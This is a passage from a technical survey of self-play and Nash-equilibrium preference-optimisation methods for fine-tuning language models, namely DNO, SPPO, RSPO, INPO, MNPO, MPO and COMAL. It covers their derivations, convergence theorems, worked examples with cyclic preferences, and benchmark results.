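The exact update maximises P(π beats π_t) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t). The old policy scores exactly 1/2 on this objective, because it ties with itself and has no distance to pay for. The new policy must score at least as much, so

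P(π_{t+1} beats π_t) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) · KL(π_{t+1}, π_t).

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. In the example, the first step from the uniform policy produces a policy that beats the uniform one 50.5% of the time. But the guarantee covers each policy only against its predecessor. When preferences are cyclic, a series of these improvements can lead back to the starting policy, just as training against the latest winner does.

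A second result bounds the error in a single round of training, measured by the total variation distance between the trained policy and the exact update. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the two assign to any set of answers. The bound on its square, averaged over prompts, shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training pairs, and grows with the logarithm of the number of policies the model can represent. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the exact update and that the quantities in the regression are bounded.

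The bound also contains a factor for how well the training pairs cover the answers that the exact update and the trained policy are likely to give. In the worst case, this factor is enormous for a language model. Rosset and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changes a model too little for the worst case to arise, and they recommend drawing most pairs from the current policy. They expect each round's error to add to the bound that Swamy and colleagues proved for the average policy, though they agree that deploying the average policy is unrealistic.

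### The practical version of DNO

The experiments use a simpler procedure called DNO-Prct. It starts from a fine-tuned model and repeats the following steps with new prompts in each round.

1. The current model, or student, writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The program adds an answer to the same prompt from a teacher, GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models.
3. GPT-4-Turbo also acts as the judge. It reads all six answers together and scores each on a six-point scale for qualities such as correctness and conciseness.
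4. The program builds pairs whose winner scored at least 5 and whose loser scored at least two points less. If the student wrote the winner, a gap of one point is enough.
5. It mixes in some pairs from earlier rounds, at most 30% from the previous round and 15% from the one before, so that the student doesn't return to old mistakes.
6. It trains the student for at most one pass over these pairs with the DPO loss, using the student from the start of the round as the reference policy.

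After the last round, the developer keeps whichever model did best on validation data.

This procedure replaces DNO's loss with DPO's. Win rates lie between zero and one, so DNO's target σ(G) lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The DPO loss sets the target to 1 for every pair, which corresponds to an infinite gap. Only the short training keeps the gap from growing without limit. Rosset and colleagues justify the substitution by noting that multiplying both the win rates and 1/η by the same constant leaves the exact update unchanged. With a large enough constant, the targets of clearly separated pairs come close to 1, so they keep only pairs with a large margin. They acknowledge that a large constant weakens their error bound.

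The judge is a more serious departure for cyclic preferences because it gives each answer a single number. The six answers to a prompt therefore always form a ranking, possibly with ties, and the training pairs from one round cannot contain a cycle. Rosset and colleagues describe the judge as a "best-effort general preference model" because it scores the answers side by side.

There is some evidence that the scores depend on the competing answers. By the third round the teacher's answers averaged 4.59 points, but they averaged 4.87 in another run with a weaker student, apparently on the same prompts. The scores are therefore not quite a fixed reward, though they still cannot show a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

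The answers that the student has to beat also include the teacher's, whereas in the theory the opponent is only the current policy. Wu and colleagues describe practical DNO as essentially iterative DPO, which repeats DPO with new answers from the latest model. Rosset and colleagues largely agree and present the similarity as deliberate. They conclude that carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the Nash policy of any preference function, but they did not test it on cyclic preferences.

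### DNO's results in 2024

The starting model was Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Most runs used UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 prompts, and trained on a different third of it in each of three rounds. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's own answers. Automatic judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for length.

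| Training after the starting model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 10.8% | 1,174 |
| Imitation of preferred answers | 8.0% | 11.6% | 1,420 |
| SPIN | 16.1% | 16.2% | 1,922 |
| DPO on a fixed data set | 18.2% | 19.5% | 1,884 |
| DNO with only the teacher's wins | 19.2% | 21.6% | 1,795 |
| DNO | 25.0% | 22.6% | 2,228 |

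SPIN, an earlier self-play method, always treats the teacher's answer as the winner, without using a judge. Rosset and colleagues attribute its weak result to cases where the student's answer was better. By the last round of DNO, the student had beaten the teacher in 64% of the new pairs, so a model trained only on the teacher's wins misses most of the useful comparisons. The table supports this explanation less strongly than Rosset and colleagues suggest, because adding the student's wins raises the raw win rate by nearly six points but the length-adjusted rate by only one.

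The paper's best-known figure, 33%, comes from a separate run with six rounds and about ten times as many prompts. The rise from 7% to 33% given in the abstract compares the starting model's raw win rate with the final model's length-controlled win rate. The length-controlled rate rose from 10.8% to 33.1%, and the raw rate from 7.0% to 34.4%. The average answer more than doubled in length, to 2,683 characters.

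Other tests showed less improvement. On MT-Bench, in which a model scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, the larger run's score rose from 6.88 at the start to 6.97 at the end. After three rounds of the smaller run, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average over six multiple-choice and reasoning tests rose slightly.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote the teacher's answers, scored the training data, and was both the opponent and the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, so some of the gain may come from learning that model's preferences. The comparisons in the table are also weak evidence about whether the game theory helps. They suggest that newly generated answers and a judge help, but ordinary iterative DPO provides both.

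### SPPO: one answer at a time

Wu and colleagues kept the equation for a single answer and fitted it with a squared loss. The ideal policy for the next round minimises the average, over answers y sampled from π_t, of

[ log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − ( η · P(y beats π_t) − log Z_t ) ]².

As in SPO, the program estimates the win rate from K sampled answers, except that each answer's average, P̂(y), includes a tie with itself. The remaining term, log Z_t, could also be estimated from samples, but Wu and colleagues replace it with the constant η/2. The loss becomes

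[ log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · ( P̂(y) − 1/2 ) ]².

The new policy should give an answer more often than the old one did if that answer wins more than half its comparisons, and less often if it wins fewer than half.

Suppose the policy in the A-B-C example is uniform and five samples are A, A, B, C and C. A ties with both copies of itself, beats B 90% of the time and beats each C 40% of the time. Its estimated win rate is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 5 = 54%. With η = 1, the target for the log-ratio is 0.54 − 0.5 = 0.04. The log-ratio starts at zero because training starts from π_t, so the first gradient step raises the probability of A. The loss for A reaches zero when its probability has grown by a factor of e^0.04, from 33.3% to 34.7%. The estimated win rates for B and C are 46% and 48%, so their targets are −0.04 and −0.02.

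The exact update would raise A to 36.7%. Most of the difference comes from the small sample, which underestimates A's true win rate of 60%. Approximating log Z_t as 0.5 contributes very little, since its exact value here is 0.503.

### When one half is a good approximation

A policy's average win rate against itself is always 1/2, so log Z_t lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8. The constant η/2 is therefore accurate for small η whatever the preferences are, but it can be far off for large η.

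Wu and colleagues consider two extreme cases with very many answers. If a fair coin decides which answer wins each pairing, log Z_t approaches η/2. If the answers have a strict order and the better one always wins, log Z_t approaches log((e^η − 1) / η). The second limit is about 0.54η when η = 1, but almost η when η = 1,000, the value in their experiments. They chose η/2 partly because irrational and cyclic preferences motivated the work. But the coin-flip case is an odd basis for training, because every answer then wins half its matches against the policy and there is nothing to learn.

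The choice greatly changes the targets. With η = 1,000, an answer that wins 70% of the time gets a target of +200. If the answers had a strict order, its exact target would be about −293, because the exact update would move almost all the probability to the very best answers. In the A-B-C example with exact win rates, A's target would be 100, but its probability can at most triple, a log-ratio of 1.1. Long answers start with tiny probabilities, which have more room to grow, but a policy still cannot meet such targets for many answers at once. In practice, the learning rate and the length of training determine how far the policy moves.

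Wu and colleagues can reasonably defend the constant as a baseline. At the start of a round, the gradient for an answer is proportional to its win rate minus the constant. If the answers are a random sample from the current policy, changing the constant changes the noise in the gradient but not its average. The experiments don't meet this condition, because they train only on the best and worst of five sampled answers. The value of 1/2 matters there because it normally ensures that the best answer's probability rises and the worst answer's falls.

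The convergence theorem assumes that each regression is exact and uses log Z_t instead of the constant. It states that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the step size does too. The experiments use three rounds and a step size of 1,000. Even with the best step size, the regret bound for three rounds is informative only for rivals within a KL divergence of 1.5 of the starting model, so the theorem gives a reason to use the loss but does not explain the experimental results.

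### What DPO leaves undetermined

DPO sees only the difference between two log-ratios. Let a be the log-ratio of the winner and b that of the loser, both divided by η and measured against the reference policy. For a pair that the winner always wins, the losses are

DPO: −log σ(a − b)

SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)².

If a = 1/2 and b = −1/2, the DPO loss is 0.31. It is also 0.31 if a = −4.5 and b = −5.5. In that second case, both answers have become much less likely, and the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. The SPPO loss is zero in the first case and 50 in the second.

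Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Pal and colleagues (2024), in which DPO lowered the probability of losing answers but barely changed that of winning ones. IPO has the same weakness, because it also fits only the gap between winning and losing answers. DNO's original loss would avoid this weakness if the data contained enough pairs for each prompt, but its practical version uses the DPO loss on a few selected pairs. SPPO's squared loss doesn't depend on game theory, so a developer could also apply it to rewards from a Bradley-Terry model.

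### SPPO's results in 2024

SPPO used no answers or judgements from GPT-4 in training. Its oracle was PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters that takes two answers together and predicts the winner. PairRM's predictions can form cycles, unlike the scores in practical DNO. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds, each on a different third of the UltraFeedback prompts. They also ran iterative DPO and IPO with the same data and oracle. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 17.1%.

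| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |

SPPO was the only one of the three that kept improving. The company Snorkel had already released a stronger model, trained with iterative DPO from the same starting point and with the same oracle. That model, the best DPO model available, scored 26.4%, about two points below SPPO. With 805 prompts, each figure has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. On raw win rate, SPPO led 31.0% to 30.2%, and its answers were considerably shorter.

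SPPO also beat Snorkel's model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, by 23.3 to 20.7, and the two scored about the same on MT-Bench. SPPO roughly preserved the starting model's accuracy on GSM8K, at 42.7%, while the group's own DPO run fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, three rounds of SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

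These results favour SPPO as a training method, but two others make it doubtful that SPPO succeeded by solving the game. When PairRM judged the models against one another, the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model, but a Nash policy for PairRM's preferences could not lose to any rival in such a comparison. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers. That would explain why GPT-4 disagrees with PairRM, but exploiting the bias is also a way to win the training game, so the SPPO policy was still some way from the game's equilibrium.

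Wu and colleagues also repeated the experiment estimating each win rate from only the selected best and worst answers, although they still picked these two from five. After three rounds the length-controlled win rate was 28.3%, almost the same as before. The method can respond to cycles because it uses a win rate against the whole policy, yet here a single direct comparison did nearly as well. Perhaps cycles were rare among these answers, or perhaps three rounds were too few for them to matter. Later groups re-implemented DNO and ran SPPO with other preference models, which allows a more direct comparison of the two methods.

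### RSPO: bringing back the reference policy

SPPO compares each new policy with the one from the previous round and has no penalty for moving away from the original model. Small changes can therefore accumulate over many rounds, until the policy writes answers unlike any that PairRM learned to judge. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with SPPO, tested this by running SPPO for nine rounds. In this replication, the Mistral model's length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third round and fell to 24.5% by the ninth. The average answer length grew from 1,802 characters after the first round to 3,402.

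They attribute the decline to over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in the preference model. The growing response length fits this explanation. Repeated prompts may also be partly responsible, since nine rounds have to reuse prompts if each uses a third of the data.

RSPO adds a term to the SPPO loss:

SPPO loss + λ · R(π, μ),

where μ is again the reference policy, λ sets the strength of the penalty and R measures the distance between the two policies. Tang and colleagues tried several distances:

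- Reverse KL is the usual penalty, KL(π, μ).
- Forward KL is KL(μ, π), which becomes large when π stops giving answers that μ often gives.
- The chi-squared divergence depends on the square of π(y) / μ(y) − 1, so it punishes a large increase in an answer's probability much more heavily than reverse KL does.

Nash-MD must sample from a blend of two models, and its derivation works only with reverse KL. RSPO samples from the current policy alone and allows other penalties. Tang and colleagues prove that its last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the game with the chosen penalty, provided the penalty curves at least as strongly as the entropy function. Forward KL does not meet this condition. The theorem also requires a step size no larger than the penalty weight, and SPPO's default step size of 1,000 is far above the weights they tested, 0.01 to 1.

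The best combination for Mistral was a forward KL penalty with weight 0.1 and a reverse KL penalty with weight 0.5. With it, the model reached a length-controlled win rate of 35.4% after three rounds, compared with 28.5% for the original SPPO model. Reverse KL alone gave 34.2% and chi-squared gave 30.0%. Reverse KL worked best for the other two starting models, raising the win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 50.5% to 51.8% for Gemma-2-2B.

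SPPO was still improving at round three, so the improvement there can't simply come from preventing its decline. The penalty didn't keep answers short either, since the Llama model's average length rose from 2,066 to 2,504 characters. Tang and colleagues suggest that the reference policy gives useful guidance throughout training and makes up for some of PairRM's errors.

The Mistral result is sensitive to tuning. Reducing the forward KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the win rate from 35.4% to 32.2%, and the group compared many settings on the same benchmark, which tends to overstate the best setting's performance. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, gave nearly equal scores for overall quality, 0.719 for RSPO and 0.716 for SPPO. Under PairRM, the RSPO model beat the SPPO model 57% of the time but was even with a model trained by SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses a fixed data set and no self-play.

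The penalty had a clearer effect on variety. Tang and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers overlapped in wording with Self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied answers. Over three rounds, the score rose slightly under SPPO, from 0.751 to 0.758, and fell with the reverse KL penalty, from 0.747 to 0.691. Staying close to a reference policy that gives many different answers preserves some of that variety, even though a reverse KL penalty often makes a policy concentrate on a few answers.

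## Mid-2024: INPO learns from single comparisons

SPPO estimates win rates by comparing every pair of sampled answers, which takes 10 judge calls per prompt for five answers and 28 for eight. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced INPO, which makes a similar update without estimating win rates, using only two answers and one verdict on which is better.

### The update

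INPO solves the same regularised game as Nash-MD. A greedy program would look in each round for the policy that does best against the current one, π_t. Zhang and colleagues reject this because the next policy can land far from π_t, and the regret can then keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Online mirror descent takes a more cautious step:

π_{t+1} = the π that maximises η · Σ π(y) · [ P(y beats π_t) − τ · log(π_t(y) / μ(y)) ] − KL(π, π_t).

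The square bracket holds an answer's win rate minus a charge if π_t already gives that answer more often than μ does. The last term keeps the new policy near π_t. The solution is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)).

This update reweights Nash-MD's blend of the current and reference policies by win rates against π_t. (Zhang and colleagues write η for the inverse of the step size used here.) MTPO had already used the same update, and INPO adds a way to fit it from single comparisons.

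### Why one verdict is enough

Give each answer the number

g(y) = log π(y) − ητ · log μ(y) − (1−ητ) · log π_t(y),

which measures how much more often the candidate policy π gives the answer than the blend does. For the exact update, g(y) equals η · P(y beats π_t) minus the logarithm of the normalising sum. That sum is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the program subtracts one answer from another, as it does in DNO:

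g(y) − g(y') = η · [ P(y beats π_t) − P(y' beats π_t) ].

The right side still contains two unknown win rates. INPO replaces it with a constant. The program draws y and y' from π_t, asks the oracle once, labels the winner y_w and the loser y_l, and minimises

[ g(y_w) − g(y_l) − η/2 ]².

Over many verdicts on the same pair, the target for g(y) − g(y') averages η · [P(y beats y') − 1/2]. This depends only on the direct match between the two answers, while the mirror-descent update depends on how each does against π_t. But the policy can't fit every pair separately, because each answer has only one g. The least-squares solution sets each answer's g to the average of its targets over all its opponents. Since the opponents come from π_t, g(y) is η · [P(y beats π_t) − 1/2] up to a constant shared by all answers, and the differences between answers are exactly those of the mirror-descent update.

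The A-B-C example shows the correction at work. Let π_t and μ both be uniform, and let η = 1.

| Pair | Average target from direct matches | Least-squares fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.400 | 0.133 |
| B over C | 0.300 | 0.033 |
| A over C | −0.100 | 0.167 |

The first two targets imply 0.7 for A over C, but the third target is −0.1. Least squares spreads the 0.8 mismatch evenly over the three pairs, and the fitted values equal the differences between the answers' win rates of 60%, 46.7% and 43.3%. A therefore gains 18% relative to C, as it does under DNO's original loss, although the oracle usually prefers C to A.

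Zhang and colleagues prove the general result by expanding the squares. The loss with the true win rates and the loss with the constant both contain the average of [g(y) − g(y')]². Their cross terms both equal −4η times the average of g(y) · [P(y beats π_t) − 1/2] over answers from π_t. The remaining terms are constants, so the two losses have the same minimiser.

The proof requires both answers to be independent draws from the current policy, and it requires the program to keep every verdict. Using fewer judge calls also makes the targets noisier. If two answers are equally good, the right target is zero, but each verdict gives either +η/2 or −η/2, and these average out to about zero only over many comparisons. Zhang and colleagues left the analysis of how many comparisons this takes, along with other finite-sample questions, to future work.

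### What INPO takes from IPO

Written out, the loss is

[ log(π(y_w) / π(y_l)) − ητ · log(μ(y_w) / μ(y_l)) − (1−ητ) · log(π_t(y_w) / π_t(y_l)) − η/2 ]².

The first logarithm measures how strongly the new policy favours the winner. The next two subtract how strongly the reference policy and the current policy already favoured it, weighted as in the blend. The constant η/2 is the preference that the new policy should add. Because the error is squared, overshooting this target raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities widens. Like DPO and IPO, INPO controls only this gap.

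When ητ = 1, the current policy drops out of the loss and the constant becomes 1/(2τ). The result is the IPO loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who had already used single comparisons in place of win rates, though against a fixed opponent.

Four months before INPO, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) had moved IPO closer to self-play in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. In their online IPO, the policy being trained generates both answers. They proved that the fixed point of this training is the equilibrium of the regularised game. Its expected gradient is the same as that of self-play using Nash-MD with β = 0, but can be less noisy because online IPO updates the probabilities of both answers in a pair, while Nash-MD updates only one. Training DPO on newly generated answers does not make it equivalent to online IPO. They show that with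 only two possible answers, the equilibrium is a fixed point of online DPO only if each answer wins half the time.

Online IPO relies on fresh answers after every small step. Generating a large batch and training on it for a while is much more efficient, but fully minimising the IPO loss on each batch is the greedy step that Zhang and colleagues warn against. In the A-B-C example, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, greedy steps make A the most frequent answer after the first two rounds, C after the third, B after the fourth and A again after the fifth, by then at 85%. INPO's term for π_t makes large batches safe in this example. With ητ = 1/3, as in INPO's experiments, the policy spirals in to the regularised equilibrium of 47.8% A, 15.9% B and 36.3% C.

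### What the theorems cover

Zhang and colleagues give one guarantee for the average policy and one for the final policy. Both concern the regularised game, and both assume that every round reproduces the exact update. For a suitable step size, the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. For the final policy, each round satisfies

KL(π*_τ, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*_τ, π_t) + 8η²C²,

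where π*_τ is the regularised equilibrium and C is the larger of 1 and Bτ. B is a limit on |log(π(y) / μ(y))| for every answer and every policy that training passes through, and the proof assumes that such a limit exists. If the step size falls over time as in Nash-MD, the distance after T rounds is at most 32C² / (τ²(T + 1)). Nash-MD's bound is at least four times tighter and doesn't involve B, but its opponent is a blend that no program can sample exactly. INPO only has to sample from the current model.

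Without the penalty, the factor 1 − ητ becomes 1 and the distance no longer shrinks, so only the average policy keeps its guarantee.

The experiments used a step size of 200 and a τ of about 0.0017. A penalty this small keeps the regularised game close to the original, so a rival within a KL divergence of 20 from the reference policy can beat the regularised equilibrium at most 53.3% of the time. But it also makes the convergence bound useless, because after three rounds the bound still allows a KL divergence in the millions.

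### The Llama-3 experiment

INPO started from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version of Llama-3-8B, which had learned from example answers but had no preference training. It ran for three rounds, with about 20,000 new prompts in each. The oracle was either an eight-billion-parameter preference model or a Bradley-Terry reward model.

The program sampled eight answers to each prompt and looked for the best and the worst, rather than training on random pairs. The reward model could rank the answers directly. With the preference model, the program ran a knockout tournament, comparing winners with winners and losers with losers until one answer was left on each side. It then compared these two and kept the pair only if the supposed best answer won. This takes eleven calls per prompt, fewer than the 28 needed to compare every pair but more than the one needed for a random pair.

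The selection breaks the conditions of the proof, since the best and worst of eight answers are not independent draws. The final check matters even more when preferences are cyclic. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the majority's choice always wins. In a smaller tournament with four answers, A, B, B and C, A beats one B and the other B beats C. A then beats the remaining B to become the best answer, while C loses to the other B and becomes the worst. But C beats A in the final check, so the program discards the pair. If the answers had a strict order, the best would always beat the worst, so apart from ties the check removes a prompt only when the judge's choices contain a cycle. The experiment therefore discarded comparisons that INPO's theory handles correctly.

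Zhang and colleagues compared INPO with iterative DPO and SPPO from the same starting model. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Method | Oracle | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0% | 10.2% | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
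| INPO | reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

The 42.6% on AlpacaEval is a large improvement over both rivals and put an eight-billion-parameter model ahead of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, which scored 40.5%. But Claude 3 Opus led on Arena-Hard by 60.4% to 37.8%, so the AlpacaEval result is a poor guide to overall ability.

Zhang and colleagues see the preference model's advantage as evidence for general preferences. The results with the reward model make that hard to accept as the main explanation. A reward model's judgements cannot form a cycle, yet INPO with a reward model beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, INPO's lead was larger with the reward model (10.5 points) than with the preference model (8.2). The preference model did help INPO, but it may just be more accurate, as it was on a reward-model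 benchmark that the paper cites.

The test of the KL penalty supports the same conclusion. Removing the penalty (τ = 0) lowered INPO's AlpacaEval score from 42.6% to 41.6% with the preference model, and from 37.6% to 35.4% with the reward model. The penalty helped on all three benchmarks with both oracles, though a one-point change is within sampling error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Without the penalty, INPO uses the same unregularised game as SPPO, but it still scored nearly nine points higher. That gap must come from the loss, the choice of training pairs or the settings. Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for INPO and ran SPPO from its public code.

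INPO's lead was smaller when training started from a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. INPO reached 41.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 39.2% for SPPO and 35.4% for iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues think this model had less room to improve because its developers had already applied RLHF.

None of the methods damaged general ability much. When training started from the SFT model, the average score on six academic tests rose from 55.5% to 60.0% with INPO, 59.5% with SPPO and 58.8% with iterative DPO. Most of INPO's gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from school mathematics. When training started from the Instruct model, the average barely changed.

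### MNPO: several opponents

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind SPPO, extended INPO to games with more than two players. They argue that a single opponent poorly represents annotators who differ from one another, and that a policy trained against a larger population of opponents should be more robust.

In MNPO, n policies each answer the prompt. An oracle compares one player's answer with the whole group of other answers, and player i receives

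P(y_i beats all the other answers) − τ · KL(π_i, μ).

A policy π* is an equilibrium if no player can do better by switching to another policy while all the others use π*. If the KL terms are negligible, each player then wins 1/n of the contests.

This guarantee is weaker than the two-player one, which holds against any rival. With three players, the equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two opponents who change together can push the third player's win rate below 1/3. Winning a third of three-way contests also doesn't mean beating each rival in a direct match.

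Wu, Huang and colleagues derive an update that uses a different payoff, the average of an answer's pairwise win rates against the other policies. Under that payoff, playing against n − 1 copies of a policy is the same as playing against one. If all players use the same policy at equilibrium, that policy is therefore the two-player Nash policy, which wins half its matches. Adding players can change how training proceeds, but not which policy it should reach.

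In the version for language models, the opponents are earlier checkpoints of the model itself. The loss keeps INPO's form but subtracts a weighted sum over several past policies:

[ log(π(y_w) / π(y_l)) − Σ λ_j · log(π_{t−j}(y_w) / π_{t−j}(y_l)) − target ]².

INPO is the special case of MNPO that gives the current policy weight 1 − ητ and the reference policy weight ητ. In practice, MNPO samples both answers from the current policy, so it never compares answers from older policies. The older policies are only additional policies that the new one should stay near, which makes practical MNPO closer to INPO with more past policies than to a game among many players.

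The experiments started from Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google, and ran for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-5-mini judged the benchmarks, so the scores are not comparable with those in the INPO table.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
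| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

MNPO gained 1.2 points over INPO on AlpacaEval, which is within the sampling error, and 4.2 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard scores may be unreliable, because GPT-5 got only 41.4% in the same evaluation, less than the nine-billion-parameter starting model. The tuning was also unequal. The group searched over MNPO's step size and the weights given to past policies, but ran INPO with the settings from its original paper.

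In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, Wu, Huang and colleagues claim that MNPO gets better results with heterogeneous annotators and handles non-transitive preferences, which can form cycles. In the September 2025 experiments, a single reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the training judgements. It gives each answer one score, so those judgements contained no cycles and no disagreement between annotators.

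MNPO averaged 48.1% on mathematics and coding tests, and INPO averaged 47.1%. Most of that difference comes from AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition exam on which MNPO solved one problem and every other method solved none.

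## Late 2024: why self-play circles, and how MPO and COMAL make the last policy converge

SPO, DNO and SPPO have convergence guarantees only for the average of the policies produced during training. But developers release the final policy. When preferences are cyclic, exact multiplicative weights can move that policy further from the Nash policy with every update.

### Why the distance grows

Suppose the Nash policy π* is fully mixed, meaning that it gives every answer some probability, as in the A-B-C example. Every answer then wins exactly half its matches against π*, so π* wins exactly half its matches against any policy π_t. Taking the logarithm of the multiplicative-weights update and averaging over answers from π* gives

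KL(π*, π_{t+1}) − KL(π*, π_t) = log [ Σ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)) ] − η/2.

The sum is the average of an exponential, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least the exponential of the average. The average win rate is 1/2 because π_t ties with itself, so the logarithm is at least η/2 and the distance to π* cannot fall. If π_t gives every answer some probability, the distance stays the same only when all the win rates are equal, which means π_t is already a Nash policy.

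For small steps, the increase is about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates. A smaller step size therefore slows the drift but never reverses it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the distance stays constant and the policy follows a closed loop. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves a similar conservation law for a broader class of games, and *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) uses the same distance to show that strategies drift towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability.

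The table shows the A-B-C example, starting from a uniform policy with η = 4. The last column gives the highest win rate any rival can achieve against the policy.

| Updates | A | B | C | KL from Nash policy | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.12 | 60.0% (A) |
| 4 | 73.3% | 2.8% | 24.0% | 0.30 | 56.5% (C) |
| 13 | 9.3% | 2.3% | 88.4% | 0.45 | 72.8% (B) |
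| 18 | 8.7% | 73.6% | 17.8% | 0.84 | 77.6% (A) |
| 21 | 84.5% | 14.0% | 1.5% | 1.43 | 55.5% (A) |

The policy favours A, then C, then B, and then A again. A developer who stopped after 18 updates would release a model that loses to A more than three quarters of the time. The average of the 22 policies gives A 36.5%, B 18.3% and C 45.2% of the time, and no rival beats it more than 52.8% of the time. But to use the average, the developer would have to store all 22 models and keep them ready to answer. At two bytes per parameter, 22 copies of an eight-billion-parameter model take up about 350 gigabytes.

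Self-play circles because the preferences are cyclic. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy always gives that answer and wins more than half its matches against any other policy. The distance to the Nash policy can then fall, and with small enough steps the final policy converges.

### What a fixed reference policy costs

Nash-MD and INPO avoid the circling, but their final policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game, which can lose to a rival policy in the original game. In the A-B-C example with a uniform reference policy μ and τ = 0.1, the best rival beats this equilibrium only 52.7% of the time.

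A skewed reference policy gives rivals a larger advantage. Suppose the model gives A 90% of the time before preference training, and B and C 5% each. With the same τ, the regularised equilibrium gives A 86.9%, B 0.2% and C 12.9% of the time. A rival that always answers C beats this equilibrium policy 58.6% of the time, slightly more than the 57.5% it wins against the untrained model. More training with the same reference policy and τ cannot help, because the policy is already at the regularised equilibrium.

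Lowering τ to 0.01 reduces C's win rate to 51.4% but slows convergence about a hundredfold, as it does under Nash-MD's bound. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) proves that mirror descent on the regularised game shrinks the distance to that game's equilibrium by at least a fixed fraction per step. At the largest step size the theorem permits, this fraction is about 1% for τ = 0.1 and 0.01% for τ = 0.01.

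### Moving the reference policy

Liu and colleagues keep τ at a convenient size and move the reference policy instead. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, developed the same idea independently and called their method MPO. In both methods, the ideal algorithm has three steps:

1. Solve the regularised game with the current reference policy.
2. Make the solution the new reference policy.
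3. Repeat.

The solution of each game satisfies

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(P(y beats π_{t+1}) / τ).

This is multiplicative weights with a step size of 1/τ, except that the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. The new policy appears on both sides of the equation, so finding it means solving a game.

That one change reverses the effect of Jensen's inequality. If Z is the sum that normalizes the new probabilities, rearranging the update shows that 1/Z is the average of exp(−P(y beats π_{t+1}) / τ) over answers from the new policy. By Jensen's inequality, 1/Z is now at least exp(−1/(2τ)), so log Z is at most 1/(2τ). The distance to the Nash policy changes by log Z − P(π* beats π_{t+1}) / τ. Since π* wins at least half the time, the distance cannot increase.

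Liu and colleagues show that each update reduces the distance by at least KL(π_{t+1}, π_t). The starting distance is finite, so the updates must eventually become very small. If an update leaves a fully mixed policy unchanged, every answer has the same win rate against that policy, so that policy is Nash. The argument works for any τ above zero, so a developer can change τ between games without having to shrink it towards zero.

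Starting from the skewed model, with τ = 0.1, the A-B-C example develops as follows.

| Games solved | A | B | C | KL from Nash policy | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.938 | 57.5% (C) |
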